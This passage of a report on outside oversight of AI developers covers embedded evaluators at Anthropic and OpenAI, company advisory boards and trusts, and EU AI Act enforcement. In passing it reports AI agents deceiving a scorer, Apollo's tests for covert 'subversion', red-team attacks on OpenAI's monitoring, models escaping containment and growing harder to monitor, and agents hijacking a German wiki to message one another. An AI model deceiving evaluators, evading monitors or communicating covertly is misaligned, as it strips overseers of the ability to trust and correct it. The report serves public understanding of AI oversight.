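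After METR published, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for the company's safety framework, replied on X that he had reached many of the same conclusions. He wrote that AI was accelerating the company's work, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". Brinsa quotes the post from the Associated Press. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could show other developers how to go faster.

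The reply is candid by corporate standards, and in substance it concedes METR's point about uncertainty. As reported, it includes no correction to the August wording and no change to a model, safeguard or training schedule. METR's access changed informed readers' beliefs about Anthropic, but there is no sign yet that it affected what Anthropic does with its models.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four would look mainly at models during training and internal use, where pre-release tests had missed the most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but not the access they were offered. Altman had promised access like an employee's, but OpenAI offered "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment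 needs. Mowshowitz calls this a retreat from the pledge, hopes the pilot will lead to something better, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

Apollo's part is the most precisely defined. Its team will test four claims about "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developer:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
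3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

For the first stage, Apollo gets selected models, including unreleased ones and saved versions from partway through training. It also gets training data, records of changes made during training, monitoring records, and conversations with researchers.

Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from these conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing an engineer's mistaken remark as fact, but it could also discourage employees from sharing the most useful information. An employee who wants to reveal that managers ignored a warning knows that Apollo can't publish the story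 unless the company confirms it or Apollo finds documents to prove it. METR, by contrast, could publish what individual Anthropic researchers had told it about hiring and experiments, subject to redaction.

METR's own work at OpenAI focuses on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. METR will choose its own priorities within that run and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring system again. In October, METR reported several new vulnerabilities in that system after one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking it.

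Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its role looks more like a consultant's. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but it will also publish some. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a recent takeover target has a more complicated relationship with its host than a charity does.

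The table compares four engagements whose terms are fairly clear.

| | METR on the break-in, at OpenAI | METR on misalignment, for Anthropic | METR on research speed, at Anthropic | Apollo's pilot, at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agents' behaviour in one incident | One section of a risk report | How fast models are improving, and why | Four claims about subversion |
| Access | OpenAI's premises | The internal risk report only | Scores of unreleased models, training metrics, about 15 interviews | Selected models, training and monitoring records, staff |
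| People and time | 3 people, 6 days | 3 authors, a light review | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | 6 people, 4 months |
| Company's power over the text | Redaction | Redaction and a veto | Redaction of anything non-public | Redaction of confidential details, attestation of staff remarks |

METR took no payment from the companies for its three evaluations. OpenAI can ask its new assessors to delay publication. Apollo may not have to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI may request cuts to the evidence behind it. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

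Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review but left it intact. In November it had no veto over METR's conclusions, but it removed most of the best evidence. The November report contained far more information that a competitor would want. Redaction will probably matter more as evaluators get deeper access, and light redaction of a shallow review is little guide to how a company will behave once an evaluator has seen its training data.

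Evaluators are in an even weaker position after the contract ends. Apollo's pilot has a fixed length, and an evaluator who wants to stay longer needs the company to agree again. In the theory of inspection, such revocable access makes a critical evaluator cautious, a problem bank examiners do not face.

### Five minimum conditions

On the day that Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedding. The signatories, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini, named five conditions that they regarded as a minimum:

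1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. They are not owned by the company, do no other significant business with it, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and speak to the board without a filter. Any redaction is time-limited and protects specific interests such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
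4. The company cannot retaliate against unflattering work, through lawsuits or by endangering the evaluator's funding.
5. Access matches that of the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

Accenture has the most trouble with the first condition, on ownership and money. It earns its revenue by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on other significant business. Accenture is so large, though, that Anthropic's fees cannot matter much to its survival, and Anthropic's own criterion, which concerns shares and dependence, is easier for it to meet. But its consultants would have to criticise a product that their colleagues are selling. METR comes much closer to meeting the first condition, but a company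 veto like the one Anthropic held over the October review is incompatible with full editorial control.

Both developers are making progress on the second, as OpenAI has four organisations and Anthropic has at least three. METR also told readers that its team was not unanimous about Anthropic's speed, the sort of disagreement the signatories want to see.

METR's work at Anthropic falls furthest short on redaction. The signatories would allow redactions that protect intellectual property, so Anthropic's reason is of a kind they accept, but they would make such redactions temporary. METR's redaction statement gives Anthropic's reason but no date on which readers will see the missing evidence. Setting a date should be feasible, because details that would help a rival today may be of little use in eighteen months. OpenAI's rule about staff remarks permits more than redactions to protect the listed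 interests, because it can keep a harmless but embarrassing statement from being published.

METR's charitable funding protects it well against losing income if a developer retaliates. Accenture lacks that protection for this work because Anthropic pays for it. A developer could also retaliate by withdrawing access, so an evaluator would need a contract that guarantees access for a term extending beyond its first unfavorable report.

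OpenAI's agreements clearly do not meet the fifth condition, because they cover only "selected" models and "some" resources, which is less than a senior safety employee can see. METR's access at Anthropic comes closer, but Anthropic could decline requests during the study of research speed, and METR had to work without direct access to the models, which a privileged employee would not normally have to do.

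Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, two of his colleagues and Charles Foster of METR signed the letter that set this standard, all in a personal capacity. Two months later their organisations accepted OpenAI's terms. They may have decided, reasonably, that limited access was better than none and that a pilot could lead to more. The danger is that the first accepted contract becomes the pattern for later ones, which is presumably why the letter calls its list a minimum and asks for somebody to codify and enforce it.

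### The dispute over METR

Most of the early embedded work has gone to one organisation, METR, so its reliability matters a good deal. In the September essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges argues that METR has too little independence, too few staff and no authority.

METR says it relies on donations, refuses gifts even from employees of frontier developers, and reports any conflicts it cannot remove. Its funders include foundations, private donors and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. This addresses the concern that the companies pay METR, but METR still depends on their goodwill. It acknowledged this in its report on early 2026, writing that its need for good relations with the companies shaped the process and that companies could exit silently. That option weakens the pressure to take part, because a company that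 leaves quietly avoids the bad impression its departure might have made.

The events of 2026 offer some evidence that METR does not lose access when it criticizes a company. It reported holes in Anthropic's monitoring in March and rejected the reasoning of a risk report in May, and Anthropic gave it more access in August. It reported holes in OpenAI's monitoring in October, and OpenAI signed a new agreement in November. But the companies could repair or live with these problems, and METR never told either of them to cancel a launch, so nobody yet knows how a developer would treat an embedded evaluator who did.

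The complaint about staff is harder to dismiss. METR lists fewer than 30 technical staff on its website, so six at Anthropic would be more than a fifth of them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, which is a lot for a charity of its size, but Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend an average of at least $400 million a year on embedded evaluation. Unless donors or governments provide much more money, most of the people doing this work may soon be paid by the developers.

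METR has no authority and has never claimed any. The criticism applies more to Anthropic, if it presents the presence of evaluators as a reason to trust its decisions. Anthropic was careful about this when it announced the Accenture deal, writing that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility".

### Evidence first, or claims first

Evaluators also disagree about how to use their access. Cotra, who works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that making evidence public should come before trying to verify companies' claims. Cotra's reasons are that the claims are too vague to verify and that the world lacks basic facts about what the models do. Apollo prefers to test stated claims, and has organised its pilot at OpenAI around doing so.

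Testing claims is useful to anyone who has to make a decision. If Apollo finds that a model attempted subversion during internal use, OpenAI's third claim is false, and OpenAI will struggle to call that a matter of interpretation. An open-ended study such as METR's account of research speed leaves far more room for argument, as the spread from 1.1 to 2.9 shows. A fixed list also lets readers notice if one of the four claims is missing from the final report.

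But someone has to choose which claims to test, and a developer will agree most readily to those it expects to pass. OpenAI's original explanation of the Hugging Face attack could have led to a testable claim that its agents could no longer reach the answers. An evaluator might have confirmed that claim and missed the agents' efforts to deceive the scorer. The investigators found those efforts because they were free to read the records and ask what had happened.

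The "factor of 2" sentence supports Cotra more than Apollo. The claim was testable, and Anthropic's central estimate narrowly passed. But readers needed the estimate and its uncertainty, which Anthropic could have published in August without waiting for an evaluator. Revealing that the figure is 1.97 and might exceed 2 doesn't show a rival how to reach it. When a developer can safely publish the evidence, having scarce evaluators vouch for a summary is a poor substitute. Evaluators are most valuable for material that has to stay private, such as training methods and unrepaired weaknesses. For that material, agreeing on a precise claim before the evaluator has seen the results gives the company less room to explain away the answer.

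## Advisory boards, review panels and trusts set up by companies

Some companies have set up bodies of outsiders with the right to advise, publish, rule on certain questions or choose directors. Because the company writes the rules, the best evidence of a body's influence comes from cases where it and the company disagreed.

| Body | What it could do | Who chose its members | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
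| DeepMind Health's reviewers (2016) | Inspect the company's health work and publish a yearly report | DeepMind | Closed after the health team moved to Google |
| Axon's ethics board (2018) | Advise and publish reports | Axon | Nine of eleven members resigned in 2022 |
| Google's AI ethics council (2019) | Advise | Google | Google dissolved it within days |
| Meta's Oversight Board (2019) | Overrule Meta on single posts, advise on policy | A formation committee, then the board itself | At work |
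| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (2023) | Elect and remove four of seven directors | Anthropic, then the trustees themselves | At work |
| OpenAI's council on well-being (2025) | Advise | OpenAI | At work |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's expert panel (2025) | Confirm or reject a claim on which a contract depended | Never announced | Lost its purpose in April 2026 |

### Panels that ended when the company changed its plans

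DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, appointed nine independent reviewers for its health work in July 2016. *New Scientist* had recently revealed that a London hospital trust was giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, which it used to develop an app that warns doctors about kidney injuries. The unpaid reviewers could question staff, commission outside specialists and publish a report each year.

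In their second public report, in June 2018, the reviewers pressed DeepMind to explain how it meant to make money from health care and how its work related to Google's. That November DeepMind settled the matter by announcing that the team behind the app would move to Google. The reviewers had no vote on the reorganisation, and their panel closed.

Google dissolved its AI ethics council nine days after announcing it in March 2019, before it could advise on anything. The council was to have eight members and meet four times a year. Within days of the announcement, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti said on Twitter that he was declining his seat. More than two thousand employees then signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How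 to design an AI ethics board* (2023), think the choice of members contributed to the failure. The episode shows that employees could force a decision that no outside adviser could have forced, but not how Google would have treated the council's advice.

OpenAI and Microsoft gave a panel greater formal power. Since 2019 their partnership had included terms that would change if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had achieved AGI. If the panel verified the claim, Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue, after a run of delayed payments. It would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted through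 2030. The two companies therefore had opposing financial interests in the panel's decision, with OpenAI standing to gain if the panel verified the claim.

Even so, the panel could only have assessed a claim that OpenAI chose to make, and its decision would have had financial consequences without affecting whether OpenAI could release the system. The decision may also have required little AI expertise. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recalls a report that the companies' 2023 agreement defined AGI as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits, which accountants could have assessed if that definition still applied.

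On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April they agreed that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032. Willison and *The Verge* both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, which left the panel with nothing to decide. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Willison's history names any members, so the panel may never have had any. The companies had created the panel by contract and could end it by contract without anyone else's agreement.

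### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now called Meta, created its Oversight Board to review its decisions to remove content from its platforms or leave it up. The board can order Meta to restore or delete a particular post. It can also recommend policy changes, and Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but may reject them.

Meta's Oversight Board used both its binding and advisory powers in a 2023 case about a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. The board overruled Meta's decision to leave up the video, which Hun Sen had posted, and Meta removed it. The board also recommended that Meta suspend his accounts for six months, but Meta refused. Suspending a head of government was riskier for Meta than deleting one video, because the company could have lost access to Cambodia.

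Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Oversight Board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. This figure counts partial adoption as adoption, and it gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a change in how Meta treats politicians. If Meta refused most of the recommendations that required major changes, as the Hun Sen case suggests, the figure considerably overstates the board's influence on Meta's important choices.

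The board also has little power over when Meta consults it. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, changes that affected far more posts than all of the board's rulings combined. In April the board complained that Meta had announced them hastily and departed from its regular procedure.

Funding and legal structure have protected Meta's Oversight Board better than they protected DeepMind's reviewers. Meta pays into a trust, which funds a company that runs the board. Schuett and colleagues put the budget at $20 million a year and cite a report that members earn six-figure salaries for part-time work. Under the trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2026), Meta cannot revoke the trust. Changing the board's charter takes the consent of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board's members,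 so neither Meta nor the board can change the board's remit alone.

The same agreement has two weaknesses. It doesn't require anyone to give the trust more money, apart from an exception in its section on liability, so the board's long-term survival depends on Meta choosing to keep funding it. And although the charter calls the board's rulings on single cases binding, the trust agreement commits Meta only to say that it and its platforms "intend to follow" them. Meta has probably complied more because defying a body it created would be embarrassing than because it fears a lawsuit.

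An AI developer that set up a body like Meta's Oversight Board would face a harder choice than Meta did. Meta handles billions of posts, and the board has ruled on roughly three cases a month. A frontier developer launches a few major models a year, and each may bring in billions of dollars. The board's history shows that a large company will accept binding rulings when each one has little effect on its business, but it is weak evidence that a company would let outsiders rule on a launch.

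### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI's council on well-being and AI can only advise the company. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), members advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI chose the members and had already consulted many of them informally, for instance about parental controls.

The council's best-known disagreement with OpenAI is about "adult mode", a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Sam Altman announced the plan on X on 14 October 2025, the day OpenAI introduced the council. He had not told his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, the members opposed the plan unanimously. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent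 on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access adult mode.

OpenAI kept working on adult mode, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. It later postponed the launch indefinitely but said adult mode was still coming. The council wanted the delay, but OpenAI had another good reason for it. At one point, its age-estimation system was misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT has about 100 million under-age users a week, so at that error rate, about 12 million would have passed as adults if the system had been applied to all of them.

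The council had predicted that minors would get through, and OpenAI's own system later gave reason to worry about this. Advisers without formal power can have influence by giving warnings that make a later failure harder to excuse. But the public learned of the council's unanimous objection only because somebody told a newspaper. If the age checks had worked well and nobody had talked, OpenAI could have launched the feature with a well-being council in place, and no outsider would have known that the council objected.

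### Anthropic's power to say no to itself

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep the company to its public mission. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust's main power comes from a special class of stock that elects and removes directors, which makes it the only body in the table that can change who runs the company that created it. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this stock at first elected one of five directors. It now carries the right to elect four of seven.

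Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four in office in October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. None of the four is known for AI research, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees may be well qualified to judge whether executives are behaving responsibly, but they would need help to judge whether a model is safe.

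Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. The majority lasted about a month, until one of those directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the company's rules at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so a vacancy that the trust could have filled gave the deciding vote to someone the trust might one day need to overrule.

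Anthropic filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, and trading began on 19 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Those matters include electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the trust and the founders together pick the whole board. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the number of founders remaining has been below three for 90 days.

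This protects the trust from impatient investors, who could otherwise have elected hostile directors to the other seats. It also leaves the founders as the only other group with much say. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, notes that because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee, by contrast, consists of two directors whom the trust appears to have chosen.

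The trust appears to have only indirect influence over whether Anthropic launches a dangerous model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's IPO filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, though they can advise and choose directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article from just before the filing, described the trust as able to block important decisions. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit rule sending the decision to release a dangerous model to the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has written authority to halt a release.

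Even if the board did take up the question, the trust's four directors would all have to support a delay if the other three opposed it. If each of the four had an 80% chance of supporting it and they decided independently, all four would do so only 41% of the time. The trust could replace a director who voted against a delay, but finding a successor may take months, as the empty seat showed, and by then the model would be on sale. The power to elect directors is therefore much more useful in long disagreements about a company's direction than in disputes about an imminent launch.

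Critics have also asked who could overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out, well before the public offering, that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. After reading the 2026 filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could still overrule the trust with the employees' support. Anthropic gives employees a separate class of stock that votes only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, employees have become a check on both the founders and the trustees, though a long delay would reduce the value of their shares.

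Outsiders can now examine more of this. In July, Yoshino and Lemos complained that the trust was almost completely opaque and that its governing agreement was secret. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among the documents that Anthropic filed in October. Securities law seems to have brought about this disclosure after three years of requests had failed. The agreements set out the trustees' powers, but the trust has had no public clash with Anthropic's management that would show how the trustees use them. Anthropic says that the trustees advise its leadership on critical decisions. This advice may matter a great deal, but outsiders have no way to measure it.

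### When a resignation works

Advisers can resign if a company ignores them. The clearest test of what resigning achieves took place at Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police.

Axon set up its ethics board in 2018. It paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, with two meetings scheduled a year. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. The advice was easier to accept because the technology was still unreliable, but the company did publicly give up a product that police forces might have bought.

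In the spring of 2022 a majority of Axon's AI ethics board advised the company not to run even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop armed drones to stop school shootings. It had not consulted the board about using them in schools. Within four days Axon had paused the project and nine of the board's eleven members had resigned.

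Nobody outside Axon can say how much the resignations contributed, because the two announcements came so close together and the plan had also drawn wide criticism from others. Several circumstances gave the resignations a better chance of influencing the company, though. Nine people left together and gave the same reason. The drones were still a concept, so Axon had no customers to disappoint. The story was already in the news, so reporters were ready to print what the members said.

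The members then lost whatever influence they had over Axon's other products. Later that year Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which, according to Schuett and colleagues, gives feedback on a limited number of products. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that recognise faces, the product the old board had argued against in 2019. The old board's former chair, Barry Friedman, could only criticise the trial in the press. If the nine members who left had stayed, they might have been able to argue against it inside the company before it began.

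Whether resigning was worthwhile depends on how much influence the board members had left. Suppose a board changes one decision a year and expects to serve for three more years. If resigning has a 50% chance of reversing a plan, it is worthwhile only if the plan matters more than six ordinary decisions. If the company has stopped listening and the board expects to change only one decision in those three years, the plan need only matter more than two. By June 2022 Axon had overridden the board's advice and then announced a bolder version of the same idea without consulting it, so the members probably had much less influence to lose than one would expect from their title.

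Threatening to resign has an advantage over resigning, because an adviser whose threat succeeds keeps the seat. But the threat works only if executives believe it and care whether the adviser leaves. An adviser paid $15,000 a year can afford to leave, so the threat is believable, but the company can also easily do without that person. A member of Meta's board would give up a six-figure salary, which makes the same threat harder to believe. In both cases the harm to the company is almost entirely bad publicity, and a little more may not matter to a company that already gets plenty.

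Employees have more leverage than outside advisers, because the company needs their work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, under which the company was helping the US military analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Employees can also use this leverage against a company's board. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

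The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman had a formal power that almost no advisory body has. They used it without first persuading the employees, and told the public little except that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had prompted the decision. Employees who were about to sell shares at a high valuation also had money at stake. A vote by a body such as Anthropic's trust to restrain management may likewise not hold if employees would rather leave with the managers.

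A resignation can also weaken a body even when it isn't meant as a protest. Kreps seems to have resigned from Anthropic's board because of a conflict of interest, and his departure left the trust without its majority for months.

### Designing a body that can survive a disagreement

*How to design an AI ethics board*, which Schuett and colleagues wrote after the failures at Google and Axon, covers a board's responsibilities, legal form, membership, decision-making and resources. It gives few firm instructions because much depends on the company, and it describes an ethics board as one more layer of defence.

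They suggest that a special committee choose the first members, that the board fill later vacancies itself, and that the company be unable to remove members because of their decisions. Google's experience supports taking more care over the first appointments. But Axon picked its first members directly and most of them still came to oppose the company, so a company's own appointees can still act independently. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, recommends similar protections for safety teams inside AI companies, modelled on the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and whom the president can remove only for cause. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which offer much less protection, but the risk is smaller than the short terms suggest because the other trustees decide who stays and management has no vote.

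Schuett and colleagues propose that a company fund its board through a trust, some years in advance, so that it cannot cut off the money after an unwelcome decision. Meta did this, and its board has survived many unwelcome decisions. The protection weakens as the money runs down, because a board in its last funded year has a reason to please the company. Yoshino and Lemos want irrevocable funding, which would help only if the commitment also covered future payments. A company could promise to always keep three years' budget in the trust, so that the board could continue for three years after the company stopped paying.

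The cases suggest that timing deserves more attention than money or membership. Axon announced its school drones, Altman announced adult mode and Meta announced the end of fact-checking before the relevant body had given its advice on the plan. After the announcement, an executive could change course only by backing down in public. Schuett and colleagues propose that a board be able to call emergency meetings, and that certain events, such as the release of a new model, trigger a meeting automatically. The automatic meetings are more valuable, since a board cannot call a meeting about a plan it has not heard of. Anthropic's trust already has a right to advance notice of some actions, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. Extending that right to any major launch would be a modest change and would leave the decision with the company.

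They also think that boards with binding powers would probably be more effective, and that the way to create them is to set up a separate legal entity with a contract. They expect few companies to agree, and add that a company could still defy a ruling and accept the legal liability. Meta's example suggests a compromise in which rulings are binding only on narrow questions. A developer might refuse to let outsiders decide whether to launch a model, but agree not to launch it until they confirm that a particular safeguard has passed a predefined test. A ruling against the developer would then require a repair and a short delay, which is closer to what Meta has been willing to accept.

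Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can disband an internal board whenever it likes. External boards at DeepMind, Google and Axon were almost as fragile, as was the panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on. A company could make it harder for itself to close a board by promising a year's notice, a budget for that year and a final report that the members may publish without its approval. Under those terms, DeepMind's reviewers could have examined the move to Google while it was happening.

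A board that meets a few times a year knows mostly what management tells it, whatever its powers. Schuett and colleagues suggest that it build relationships with trusted employees, act as a contact for whistleblowers and commission outside audits. Caputo found the same weakness at OpenAI in 2024, where the board got its information from safety groups whose members the chief executive had appointed. Anthropic could now address this fairly easily. The evaluators in its offices understand the models but have no vote, and there are no AI researchers among the trustees of the trust that chooses directors. If the evaluators could report to the trust and the directors it appoints without going through management, the people with votes would hear the evidence before a launch.

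## Laws, regulators and courts as backing for expert findings

A company can disregard an outside expert's findings, but a regulator with the same evidence may be able to demand documents, fine the company or take its model off the market. European Union law sets out how an expert warning can lead to a penalty. California and New York have passed narrower statutes, and American officials have also used laws on charities, public nuisance and deception that long predate AI.

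### Europe's route from an alert to a fine

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel that can warn the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. They cannot work for an AI provider, or hold a contract with one if the contract could affect their independence.

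Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of members to approve an alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office can then ask for more information. Once the alert is complete, the office has two weeks to decide whether to use the Commission's powers or close the alert.

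| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from the developer |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so |
| 93 | Request safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| 101 | Fine the developer |

A developer that refuses one of these requests risks a fine. But according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission cannot request safeguards against a systemic risk on the panel's evidence alone. Its own evaluation must first have raised "serious and substantiated concern".

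Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. By the inspection inequality, a fix costing €40 million would save the developer money on average if the chance of a full fine exceeded about 3.3%. If the Commission were likely to impose only a tenth of the maximum, the chance of a fine would have to exceed about 33%.

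The panel may struggle to get the evidence it needs for an alert. To ask for a developer's documents, it needs the support of a third of its members, and the AI Office can still refuse the request. Only the member leading the task and up to two colleagues may see what the developer sends. If they found something alarming, at least 28 other members would have to vote for an alert without having seen the documents. The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office requests, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

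### What the Commission has done since August

The panel has apparently not issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work since October and mentions no alerts. An alert could contain trade secrets, though, so outsiders might not learn of one immediately.

The Commission did not need an alert to act. On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

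The panel's clearest influence so far is on the Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. After meeting the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on 9 October, the panel contributed questions about every case in which a model had escaped containment. The Commission asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a trend UK AISI's researchers have documented. The companies could have ignored the same questions from an academic, but an incomplete answer to the Commission can lead to a fine.

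Before August, the Commission had no power to demand access to AI models and depended on developers to offer it. It therefore welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament about the cyber risks of Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman responded that once its powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

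Using that access requires staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that received a request. METR needed the equivalent of 2.5 people for eleven weeks to study one question at one company. The Commission can hire outside experts to evaluate models, but many of the most experienced already work with the developers.

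In comments on a draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) discussed a power to make companies turn off logging while the Commission tests their models. With logging on, a developer could see the test questions and train its next model to do well on them.

### The agents on the German wiki

In 2026, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and the Commission later said it had received an incident report.

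The outside researchers' discovery may have led to the report, but the Commission would not say when OpenAI sent it. The researchers probably deserve much of the credit if OpenAI sent it after they went public, but the law may have worked without them if OpenAI sent it earlier. Either order is possible, because OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before they said anything publicly.

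It is also unclear how soon OpenAI had to report. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the wiki posts caused measurable harm. A model can therefore do something alarming that its developer didn't intend without clearly triggering either deadline.

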